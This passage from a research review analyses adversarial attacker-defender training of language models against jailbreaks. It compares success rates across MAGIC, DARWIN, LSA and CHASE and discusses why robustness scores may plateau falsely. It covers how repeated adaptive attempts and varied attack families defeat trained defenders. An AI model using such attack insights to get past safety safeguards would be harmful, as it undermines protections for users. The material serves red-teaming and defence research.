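In the table, the attacker from round 2 and the defence from round 3 form an equilibrium, since no other defence is better against that attacker and no other attacker is better against that defence. Following best responses leads to this pair from any starting point, so there is no cycle among the saved policies. But each cell has a standard error of about 4 points, and the results of the attackers from rounds 2 and 3 against the third defence differ by only one question. Repeating the experiment could easily produce a different equilibrium or a cycle.

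A separate experiment suggests that the attackers had not finished learning. Wang and colleagues kept one defence fixed for three rounds and let only the attacker change. The agent's accuracy fell from 19% in round 1 to 12% in round 3 on average, and it fell in all six combinations of model and question set for which they tabulated results. One round was therefore not enough to find a best response even to a fixed defence. When the defence also changed, the round 3 attacker may likewise have been well short of the best attack on the third defence.

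The scores in the table also vary little because the defence had little effect on this model. The three attackers reduced accuracy to 20%, 18% and 18% with no defence, and to 22%, 21% and 23% against the defence from their own round. Similar scores are weak evidence of convergence when one side's choices hardly affect them. The defence could only list known attacks, so a different kind of defence might have ended the plateau.

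Another model, GLM-5.1, reached a very different plateau on the same questions. The first attacker reduced its accuracy from 92% to 30%, but the first defence restored it to 82%. Accuracy then stayed between 78% and 82% for the remaining rounds. In this case the attacker failed to make progress, perhaps because it had stalled. Testing this would require developing an attacker for longer against GLM-5.1's final defence. A cross-matched table for GLM-5.1 would also help, since the one above covers only Qwen3-Max.

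### Attackers from outside the training sequence

Wen and colleagues also made a cross-matched table for MAGIC, pairing attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training on 320 harmful requests. They report that the attacker improved early on and the defender adapted quickly. Later it became harder for the attacker to improve, which they interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. The table includes only attackers from MAGIC's own training, so it doesn't rule out a better attacker.

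Qi and colleagues came closest to testing defenders against a newly trained opponent. They used DARWIN's attacker against four defenders released by other groups, three from MAGIC and one from Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA), another method that trains both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 60 attempts per request and could learn from each failure. The last column below shows the success rate per attempt that would produce the average number of attempts if attempts were independent.

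| Defender | Requests that succeeded within 60 attempts | Average number of attempts | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 2.8 | 36% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 6.3 | 16% |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 12.5 | 8% |
| LSA | 92% | 20.6 | 5% |

An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed. If 5% of independent attempts succeed against a defender, at least one of 60 will succeed about 95% of the time. On one benchmark of fixed attack prompts, only 2.3% succeeded against the smallest MAGIC defender. When Wen and colleagues tested it against five existing automated methods, the attacks still succeeded on 11% to 55% of requests, down from 44% to 75% before training.

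These results make it likely that MAGIC plateaued at least partly because its attacker stalled. They are not conclusive, because DARWIN's attacker worked under different rules from MAGIC's, which wrote a single prompt at a time during training and got no feedback from earlier attempts at the same request. Qi and colleagues had also kept only strategies that worked against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for the smallest MAGIC defender, which may explain why that defender failed so quickly. Retraining MAGIC's own attacker against the frozen final defender under the original rules would be a cleaner test.

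Qi and colleagues made a similar table for DARWIN, testing attackers against guardrails from seven stages as the attacker's list grew from 50 to 200 strategies. Later attackers succeeded more often against early guardrails, and later guardrails were better at resisting early attackers. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. This pattern is typical when both sides improve, and it makes a short cycle unlikely. The attackers' results are weaker evidence, though, because the list keeps effective old strategies, so a later attacker can do nearly everything an earlier one could.

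Qi and colleagues don't claim that DARWIN has converged. They also tested the guardrails on kinds of attack excluded from training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the first-stage guardrail and 26% against the last, compared with 49% against a guardrail trained on a fixed list of 50 strategies. The continued rounds therefore seem to have helped against unfamiliar attacks too. But the researchers wrote these test prompts once and did not adapt them to the guardrail, so a new attacker could probably succeed more than 26% of the time. As with MAGIC, nobody has developed a new attacker against the final guardrail.

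### Narrower attacks as a cause of false plateaus

An attacker that keeps repeating similar attacks could create a false plateau, where scores level off because the defender has learned to resist those attacks, even though a different kind would still work. Tava's November 2026 experiment shows that an attacker can come to rely on similar attacks. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attacks at the start of training to 63% at the end.

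However, Tava's attackers had not plateaued. Their first-attempt success rate against the original, frozen defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%. Attacks also grew longer during training, which lowers their measured variety. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell less, by 28% to 32%. The experiment had no comparison group that trained against a frozen defender, so it can't show whether training both sides caused the drop in variety.

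An experiment from CHASE supports the other half of the explanation, that a defender trained on narrow attacks can look safer than it is. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained one defender on attacks from a single existing method, PAIR, and another on the more varied attacks their own attacker had discovered. They then tested both against PAIR and against methods neither had trained on, including TAP. The table shows StrongREJECT scores on one of the two sets of requests; lower scores are safer.

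| Defender | Against PAIR | Against TAP |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.629 | 0.575 |
| trained on PAIR's attacks | 0.080 | 0.522 |
| trained on CHASE's attacks | 0.451 | 0.310 |

An engineer who tested only against PAIR would have thought the first trained defender nearly secure, although it had barely improved against TAP. Each defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this problem arises over repeated rounds. A direct test would freeze the defender, take an attacker whose score has stopped rising, and also reward it for attacks unlike its earlier ones. If the attacker then succeeded more often, and a copy trained for equally long without the extra reward did not, lack of variety would be the likely cause of the plateau.
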